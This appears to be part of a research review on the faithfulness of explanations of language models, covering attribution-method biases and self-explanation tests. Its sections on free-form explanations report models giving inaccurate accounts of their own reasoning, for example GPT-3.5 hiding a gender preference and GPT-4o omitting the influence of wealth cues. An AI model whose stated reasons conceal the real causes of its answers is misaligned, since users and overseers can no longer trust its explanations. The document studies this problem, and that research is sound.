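If retraining studies can't rule out errors in the method, another approach is to remove anything a model could learn. In 2025, Kamp and colleagues trained BERT and ModernBERT on random sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. One dataset contained only "table", "the" and full stops, another contained commas and full stops, and a third contained shuffled punctuation marks. No word or position could help predict the label, so the models performed at chance level.

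For each of six methods and ten seeds, Kamp and colleagues recorded which token had the highest score in 1,000 test texts. This gives a distribution over the 20 positions and another over the tokens in the dataset. If a method has no position bias, each position should come first in about 5 per cent of the texts. The study compares distributions with the *Jensen–Shannon distance* (JS), which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. It uses this distance in three measures:

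| Measure | What it compares | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Bias-cons | The same method on models with different seeds | Average of JS(P_s, P_t) over pairs of seeds s and t |
| Bias-agg | All seeds combined, against an even distribution U | JS(P, U) |
| Bias-attr | One method a against each other method b | Average of JS(P_a, P_b) over the other methods |

Bias-cons measures how much the preference depends on the seed, so a low value means the preference is consistent across seeds. Bias-agg combines the preferences, if any, of the model and the method. Bias-attr is meant to isolate the method's preference, because all the methods explain the same models.

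The next table shows the average Bias-agg over the three datasets, calculated from the published results. A method that picked the same position in three out of four texts, and spread its other picks evenly, would have a position bias of about 0.65.

| Method | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Word, BERT | Word, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
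| Input×Gradient | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Integrated Gradients × input | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| LIME | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

(Partition SHAP is a version of SHAP that removes groups of neighbouring tokens.)

Gradient saliency had the strongest position bias in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. On ModernBERT with commas and full stops, its bias reached 0.66, and it strongly favoured the first token. ModernBERT, the newer encoder, had less position bias than BERT in 13 of 18 comparisons, but more bias towards particular words (*lexical bias*) in 15 of 18.

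Position preferences also differed between seeds, by an average pairwise distance of 0.26 for BERT and 0.21 for ModernBERT. Kamp and colleagues compared these distances with those between random picks and found that chance alone couldn't explain them.

The method that differed most from the others also had the strongest position bias in all six combinations, and the strongest lexical bias in four. Some of this is expected, because if five methods spread their picks fairly evenly and one doesn't, that one will be far from both the other methods and an even distribution. This result doesn't show that agreement is a general test of quality, because if most methods shared a bias, the outlier could be the best of them.

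### Is the bias in the method or in the model?

Kamp and colleagues attribute at least part of the bias to the methods, because if the model were the only source, all the methods would show the same preferences. When labels are random, nothing in the text predicts them, but the model's output can still depend on the text. For example, pre-training can make a model that has learned nothing useful respond more to the first token, and a faithful explanation would then highlight that token.

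Differences between methods don't settle this either, because the methods measure different things. Suppose the output is sensitive to tiny changes in the first token's embedding but hardly changes when the token is removed. Gradient saliency would rank the first token highest and LIME would not, and both would be right. But gradient saliency would mislead a user who wants to know which words led to the prediction.

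For the shuffled punctuation marks, the study's faithfulness measure, comprehensiveness, was between 0.00 and 0.01 for every method on both models. Removing the top token barely changed the output, which suggests that there was very little to explain. But some token always ranks first, even when all the scores are close to zero, so the experiment may mostly show where each method's top token falls when no token matters much. This is useful because the same pattern could also affect the lower ranks of explanations for real texts, but it doesn't show how often a method ranks the wrong word first when one word clearly matters.

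Comprehensiveness and sufficiency also failed to detect the bias. Gradient saliency scored 0.00 on both, and the less biased methods scored almost the same. A sufficiency of 0 would normally suggest a perfectly faithful explanation, but here the score is 0 because the model gives nearly the same output whatever the text contains. Kamp and colleagues suggest using near-zero scores as a warning that the model hasn't learned its task.

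### Three causal sentences in every order

The study's other experiment uses models that did learn their task. Kamp and colleagues took sentences from texts on subjects such as climate change and traffic congestion, and put them in groups of three. Every sentence in a positive group expressed a causal relation, with phrases such as "depends on", while none in a negative group did. The researchers included each group in all six possible orders and fine-tuned BERT and ModernBERT to tell positive groups from negative ones. Both models had F1 scores above 0.98.

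Each sentence appears first, second and third equally often, so if a model always relies on the same sentence, the top word should come from each position in a third of the texts. In BERT's explanations, the top word instead came from the last sentence slightly more often, especially in negative texts. ModernBERT's explanations were less biased overall. Their position bias was 0.01 to 0.03 in negative texts, but in positive texts it ranged from 0.01 for LIME to 0.11 for Partition SHAP.

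Again, the method that differed most from the others was usually the most biased. But for positive texts in the real task, that method was Integrated Gradients for BERT and Partition SHAP for ModernBERT, not gradient saliency, which was the weakest in the random-label experiment. A user therefore can't avoid one method and assume that the rest have no position bias.

Seeds made less difference here, with distances of 0.03 to 0.15, partly because there are only three sentence positions instead of 20 token positions. The models also had a clear signal to learn, which may have left less room for retraining to change which words they use.

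Kamp and colleagues expect the bias to come from the methods, because every sentence appeared equally often in every position. But BERT might rely more on the last of three equally good clues. One could test this by replacing one causal sentence at a time with a neutral one and recording the change in the logit. If replacing the last sentence has the largest effect on average, the explanations correctly favour it.

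### Do people vary less than models?

People who agree on a label can also give different reasons for it. In *Explanation Variability in Text Classification*, Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues (2026) asked 42 French speakers to read the openings of ten press articles, classify each as news or opinion, and mark the words behind their decision, using three colours for different levels of importance. They compared these highlights with LRP explanations of 100 CamemBERT models that differed only in their seeds.

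People agreed with one another more than the models did about the most important word, but the models agreed more when the comparison included every word. People usually marked a few long passages, while LRP spread its scores over many separate words.

The models' explanations were also more consistent for news than for opinion. For news, the average correlation with the mean explanation levelled off between 0.6 and 0.8. For opinion, it levelled off between 0.4 and 0.5, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2 between two models' explanations. People, by contrast, were slightly more consistent on opinion than on news, perhaps because opinion pieces contain more obvious clues.

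The ten texts were unusually clear. They came from a set of 60, and the first 26 participants had agreed unanimously on only 16 of those. Coloured highlights are also difficult to compare with continuous scores. When Bogaert and colleagues converted the LRP scores to the same four levels as the highlights, including "not marked", the difference between people and models shrank. They caution that tied scores can raise a correlation without making the explanations more alike in substance. Some of the apparent variation therefore depends on how the study presents the scores.

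The human results make it more plausible that explanations vary because models rely on different evidence, since they show that a text can contain several good grounds for the same label. The results can't show that the models used those grounds, and people may also be wrong about what led to their own decisions.

Of the 100 models, 43 labelled one opinion piece as opinion and 57 as news, although all 42 people called it opinion. The two groups' explanations shared almost no top words. Those for "news" highlighted a verb in a quotation, and those for "opinion" highlighted *raison*, from a phrase meaning "to be right to". The two sets of explanations are about different labels, and a single model could have different words for and against a label, so the contrast does not prove that LRP detects real differences between models. Explaining both labels for all 100 models would show how much of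 the difference comes from the models.

### Telling real differences from noise

Random sampling is the easiest source of variation to measure, because it requires only rerunning the method on the same model. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) varies the model's seed and the explanation method's seed separately. In one example, two runs of SHAP on the same model and the same rejected loan application had no top-three factors in common. Retraining the model generally changed the explanations more than rerunning SHAP did on the two smaller datasets, which had fewer than 1,000 rows each, but rerunning SHAP changed them more on two datasets of about 45,000 rows. The data were tables, so the balance could be different for text, but the same design would work.

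With both kinds of repetition, one can estimate how similar two models' explanations would be without sampling noise:

$$r_{\text{models}} \approx \frac{r_{\text{between}}}{r_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between runs on different models, and $r_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation between runs on the same model. If these are 0.3 and 0.6, the noise-free explanations correlate at about 0.5. The formula assumes that the noise is independent and equally strong for each model. It doesn't help with methods such as LRP and gradient saliency, for which $r_{\text{within}}$ is already 1, and it can't detect systematic errors.

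Swapping explanations between models is a way to check for those. Let F(e, m) be the comprehensiveness of explanation e when tested on model m. For models A and B with explanations $e_A$ and $e_B$, the advantage of using each model's own explanation is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(e_A, A) - F(e_B, A) + F(e_B, B) - F(e_A, B)\big]$$

For the "superb" and "brilliant" models, removing the top word in a model's own explanation lowers its output by 1, and removing the top word in the other model's explanation has no effect, so the advantage is 1. If the explanations differ only because of noise, each should work as well on the other model as on its own, and the average advantage should be about 0. A clearly positive average would show that at least some of the variation comes from differences between the models.

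This test compares explanations only within each model, so it avoids the main problem with comparing raw faithfulness scores across models. Its results still depend on how the models respond to texts with missing words. Neither Zafar and colleagues nor Bogaert and colleagues, in their 2023 CamemBERT study, report such a test, although both had the models and explanations needed to run it.

An experiment with planted words, like that of Bastings and colleagues, could give a clearer answer. Researchers could plant two tokens that always appear together, train many models with different seeds, and then delete each token separately to see which each model relies on. Some models might use one token, some the other and some both. A faithful method should identify the token or tokens each model uses, and its explanations should differ between two models only when the models use different tokens.

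## Do the same factors matter when a language model explains itself in words?

When a user asks a language model why it gave an answer, the reply is a *self-explanation*. An attribution method applies a fixed formula to a model's outputs or internals, whereas a model generates a self-explanation one token at a time, like any other text. Nothing in that process forces the explanation to depend on whatever led to the answer.

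The type of explanation, the model and the task all affect how faithful self-explanations are. Bigger models usually explain themselves more faithfully, but most of the gain comes at small sizes, and some tests show no gain.

### Asking the same question twice

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, tested three types of self-explanation. In a *counterfactual*, the model edits the text so that its answer should change. In a *feature attribution*, it lists the words that mattered, and in a *redaction* it blanks them out itself. Their *self-consistency test* checks whether the model then behaves as its explanation implies. For a word list about a film review, it works like this:

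1. Ask the model whether the review is positive, negative, neutral or "unknown", and mention that some words may be redacted.
2. Ask for the words without which the sentiment can't be determined.
3. Replace those words in the review with "REDACTED".
4. Open a new session and repeat the first question.

A word list or a redaction passes if the model can no longer classify the review. A counterfactual passes if the model now gives the requested label. The check uses a new session because a model that has just read a request for a negative review might answer "negative" for that reason alone. The faithfulness score is the share of texts that pass, among those the model classified correctly at first.

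Madsen and colleagues ran the test on two sizes of Llama 2 (7 and 70 billion parameters), two of Falcon (7 and 40 billion) and one of Mistral (7 billion). The tasks used IMDB reviews, two sets of multiple-choice questions about short stories (bAbI-1 and MCTest), and RTE, a natural language inference dataset.

No type of explanation was best for every model and task. On film reviews, counterfactuals were the most faithful type for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral and redactions for Falcon 40B. The task mattered as much as the model. Llama 2 70B's counterfactuals were reliable only on film reviews, and its word lists only on bAbI-1 and RTE. Larger models were generally more faithful, although Falcon 40B sometimes did worse than Falcon 7B. Rewording the prompts made little difference for Llama 2 70B, except when counterfactual prompts for the multiple-choice tasks didn't name the target answer.

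The comparison between models is rough because each model is scored only on the texts it classified correctly. A weaker model may therefore be scored on easier texts.

### How many words can an explanation name?

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* that the test doesn't limit the number of words. A model that redacted the whole review would pass. Madsen and colleagues saw no such behaviour, but longer lists still have an advantage.

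Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, removed this advantage by letting the model name only one word. They tested two sizes of Tulu 2, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions, on tweets, SNLI and AG News. Redacting the word the model named changed its label in only 12 to 25 per cent of cases.

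That rate is low partly because often no single word could have changed the label. Doi and colleagues also used occlusion to find the most important word in each text. On tweets, redacting that word changed the smaller model's label only 34 per cent of the time. If the model is choosing between two labels, no other single word can do better, so the 12 per cent for the words the model itself named is about a third of the maximum. Raw comprehensiveness scores can be low for the same reason.

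They then trained the models to give the word that occlusion had found. The smaller model's score on new tweets rose to 30 per cent, close to the limit. Scores rose in 15 of the 18 combinations of model, task and explanation type, and training on one type also helped with the others. The trained model has in effect learned to estimate occlusion scores, so its explanations miss redundant words, as occlusion does.

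### Bigger models change their own answers more often

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* applied the counterfactual version of the test to ten newer models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families in September 2026. It used film reviews and a two-label version of e-SNLI, with three prompting strategies. With the plain prompt, the model must make a minimal edit that would produce the opposite label. With the chat-history prompt, it must do this in the same conversation as its original prediction. With the rationale-guided prompt, it must first name the words that caused the label, then change only those.

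The table shows how often the edit changed the model's own label, in per cent, averaged over the three prompts.

| Model | Parameters | Film reviews | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 1 billion | 4 | 20 |
| Llama | 3 billion | 46 | 23 |
| Llama | 8 billion | 90 | 63 |
| Llama | 70 billion | 89 | 88 |
| Qwen | 1.5 billion | 12 | 51 |
| Qwen | 3 billion | 26 | 64 |
| Qwen | 7 billion | 74 | 84 |
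| Qwen | 14 billion | 80 | 87 |
| Qwen | 32 billion | 89 | 94 |
| Qwen | 72 billion | 87 | 94 |

In a regression that controls for task, family and prompt, each doubling of model size is associated with an increase of 11.9 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 9.2 to 14.7). But this is an average, and the gains vary greatly with model size. On film reviews, Llama gains 86 points between 1 and 8 billion parameters and nothing after that. Qwen gains nothing on either task between 32 and 72 billion. The confidence interval is probably too narrow, because the 60 results come from only ten models.

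Some of the gain at small sizes may have little to do with explanation, because a model that calls almost every review positive can't change its own label, whatever it writes. The study doesn't report how accurately the models classified the texts, so we can't tell whether this is why the smallest Llama did so badly.

The effects of model family and task are hard to separate. At 3 billion parameters, Llama does 20 points better than Qwen on film reviews and 41 points worse on e-SNLI. At about 70 billion, the gaps are 2 and 5 points. Averaged over all ten models, the two tasks differ by only 7 points.

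The prompt matters least, with averages of 62 per cent for the plain prompt, 65 for chat history and 63 for the rationale-guided version. In the paper's results, the rationale-guided prompt beats the plain one in 11 of 20 combinations of model and task, although the paper says that rationale guidance lowers faithfulness. It lowered the score for the three largest Qwen models on both tasks, however. It also tended to make the edits overlap more with human rationales, which is evidence only of plausibility.

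### Changing the answer can be too easy

One of the two models from the previous section relies only on "superb" and the other only on "brilliant". Rewriting "Superb, brilliant, funny" as "Awful, dull, unfunny" changes both models' outputs, so the edit passes for both without showing which word either one used. Any competent writer could produce this edit, and Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a model might pass by imitating people well enough in both roles, without knowing anything about itself.

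Asking a model for the smallest edit that would change its answer is a harder test. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) turned small tables of data into sentences. In one task, the model predicts from age and education whether someone earns over $50,000. There are only 1,920 combinations, so they could query the model on all of them and find the smallest edit that would work.

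When simply asked for a counterfactual, seven models succeeded 97 per cent of the time on average on the income task, but they made much larger changes than necessary. OpenAI's o3 chose the biggest house in the dataset in 46 per cent of cases when asked to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million. When the models were asked for the smallest change instead, their success rate on the income task fell to 36 per cent, with most edits stopping short of the point where the answer changes.

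More capable models did not do consistently better. In a separate test, o3 always identified which of four alternatives was closest to a given house, so it could measure distance. It seems to have been unable to predict its own answers.

The September 2026 study also asked for minimal edits, yet its large models succeeded about 90 per cent of the time. One likely reason is that they didn't have to stop near a boundary. With the plain prompt, Qwen 72B changed about a fifth of each film review, which is enough to make the new sentiment obvious.

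### Comparing what matters with what the model mentions

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, examined free-form explanations. In one example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. It preferred the woman 74 per cent of the time, and still preferred the woman 70 per cent of the time when they swapped the candidates' genders. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills but never gender.

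To measure this more generally, they had GPT-4o list the concepts in each question, such as a person's wealth or behaviour, and write versions with one concept removed or changed. They collected 50 responses to each version. A concept's causal effect is the average difference between the answers to the original and edited questions, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions of answers are identical. Its implied effect is the share of explanations that present it as a reason. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two:

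$$F(x) = \text{corr}\big(\text{causal effects},\ \text{implied effects}\big)$$

Each question contains few concepts, so the estimates are noisy. A Bayesian hierarchical model therefore pools information across questions, on the assumption that concepts of the same kind have effects of similar size.

One question describes a rich man checking an oven's temperature and a low-income man asking for help with measurements, then asks who is incompetent. The table gives each concept's causal effect, followed by how often the explanations cite it.

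| Concept | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37; 100% | 0.03; 100% | 0.03; 55% |
| The event they signed up for | 0.04; 2% | 0.03; 0% | 0.03; 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28; 2% | 0.64; 0% | 0.03; 10% |
| Faithfulness | 0.72 | −0.34 | 0.45 |

GPT-4o nearly always answered "undetermined" and cited the question's ambiguity. But when the researchers removed the information about the men's wealth, it often chose the man who asked for help, although the question was no less ambiguous. Matton and colleagues attribute this to safety training that steers the model away from judging people by social group, an influence its explanations never mention. Claude's score means very little here, because all three effects are the same to two decimal places and the correlation depends on tiny differences between them.

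They ran the method on 30 questions about social bias and 30 medical exam questions, with these results (90 per cent credible intervals in brackets):

| Model | Social bias | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |

GPT-3.5, the least capable of the three models, has the highest faithfulness score on both tasks. Because the intervals overlap so much, this is weak evidence that capability lowers faithfulness, but it is no evidence that capability raises it. The score also doesn't measure how serious each failure is. GPT-3.5's explanations more often concealed social bias, while GPT-4o's more often concealed the effect of safety training.

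### Why the studies disagree about size

The September 2026 study compares models of different sizes within one family. Matton and colleagues compare three commercial models with different training, on social-bias questions that earlier researchers designed to bring out unfaithful explanations. All three may also be above the range where size helps most, although their developers haven't published their sizes.

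The difference between editing a text and giving reasons in words isn't enough to explain the disagreement. Siegel and colleagues also tested free-form reasons, and found that larger models gave more faithful explanations across 75 models from 13 families, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They inserted a random word into each text and recorded whether the prediction changed and whether the new explanation mentioned the word. In one case, describing a building as "greyish" changed Qwen 2.5 72B's prediction from "neutral" (99.8 per cent) to "entailment" (93.8 per cent), but the explanation didn't mention the word.

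Siegel and colleagues use the correlation between whether an explanation mentions an inserted word and whether that word changes the prediction, because an explanation that repeated the entire input would mention every important word. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) bases a reward for reinforcement learning on the same two observations. But the correlation also depends on how often inserted words change the prediction. Suppose a model mentions 60 per cent of the words that change its prediction and 20 per cent of those that don't. The correlation is 0.41 if half of the words change the prediction and 0.21 if only 5 per cent do. A model whose predictions are harder to change could therefore score lower with equally good explanations. Siegel and colleagues propose a second score that avoids this problem, and it showed the advantage of larger models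 most clearly.

Not every study has found an effect of model size. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, ran several existing tests on the same 11 models and five tasks. They could neither detect a relation between model size and test results nor rule one out, and the tests often gave conflicting results for the same model.

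### Newer models

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* covers 18 models, including the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. It asks whether an explanation helps someone else predict the model's answers. A second model sees a question, the first model's answer and a similar question from the same dataset, and predicts the first model's answer to the similar question. It does this with and without the explanation. If A is the share of correct predictions, the score is

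$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain. A score of 1 means the explanations make every prediction correct, and a negative score means they make predictions less accurate. The table gives the scores in per cent, averaged over seven datasets and five predicting models.

| Family | Scores, from smallest model to largest |
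|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (0.6 to 32 billion) | 11, 16, 24, 29, 34, 36 |
| Gemma 3 (1 to 27 billion) | 18, 37, 34, 35 |
| GPT-5 (nano, mini, 5.2) | 33, 34, 35 |
| Claude 4.5 (Haiku, Sonnet, Opus) | 27, 34, 28 |
| Gemini 3 (Flash, Pro) | 31, 28 |

As in the September 2026 study, scores rise sharply with model size among small models and barely change among larger ones. A 4-billion-parameter Gemma scores higher than every commercial model tested. More reasoning before the answer helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly but did not help GPT-5.2.

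The task made a bigger difference than the model. Average scores ranged from 6 per cent on moral dilemmas about self-driving cars to 43 per cent on predicting diabetes. All the Gemma models had negative scores on the moral dilemmas. GPT-5.2 once justified letting a car continue into four men on the principle of not taking active measures, but chose to swerve when the genders were reversed. The datasets differ in many ways, so it isn't clear that moral content is the cause. However, Matton and colleagues' results on social bias also show models leaving out sensitive reasons.

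For 5 to 15 per cent of explanations, depending on the model, all five predicting models were wrong. The paper calls these explanations highly misleading, but its definition doesn't require the predicting models to have been right without them, so the explanations may not have caused all of those errors.

### Does consistency show how the model reached its answer?

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that these tests measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other. In their view, consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because different parts of the network could produce an answer and an explanation that happen to match.

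Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, calculates Shapley values for the input tokens twice, once for the answer and once for the explanation, and compares them. Unlike the other tests, it needs no edited texts, and it can detect when an explanation depends on different words from the answer. But they don't claim that it measures faithfulness either, because two outputs can depend on the same words for different reasons.

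*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested whether models draw on knowledge of themselves by replacing each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. Self-explanations were better in every family, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 models, NSG was 35.9 per cent with their own explanations and 31.7 per cent with other models' explanations, so models with no access to the one they were explaining provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. That portion could come from any sensible account of why someone might give that answer. The remaining advantage is some evidence of self-knowledge, though a model can also draw on its own written reasoning.

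Explanations from another model work much less well when they have to score individual tokens. In *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model*, Zhou, Saha and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o explain a fine-tuned encoder that judges whether medical studies are rigorous. Over ten rounds, GPT-4o could mask any tokens it chose and see how the encoder's output changed. Its scores still had an AOPC of only 0.025 to 0.029, against about 0.22 for SHAP and Integrated Gradients on the same 200 texts. These texts averaged about 400 tokens, whereas the tables in the other study had at most 13 features. GPT-4o had the data it needed to estimate each token's effect, but its scores hardly reflected those effects.
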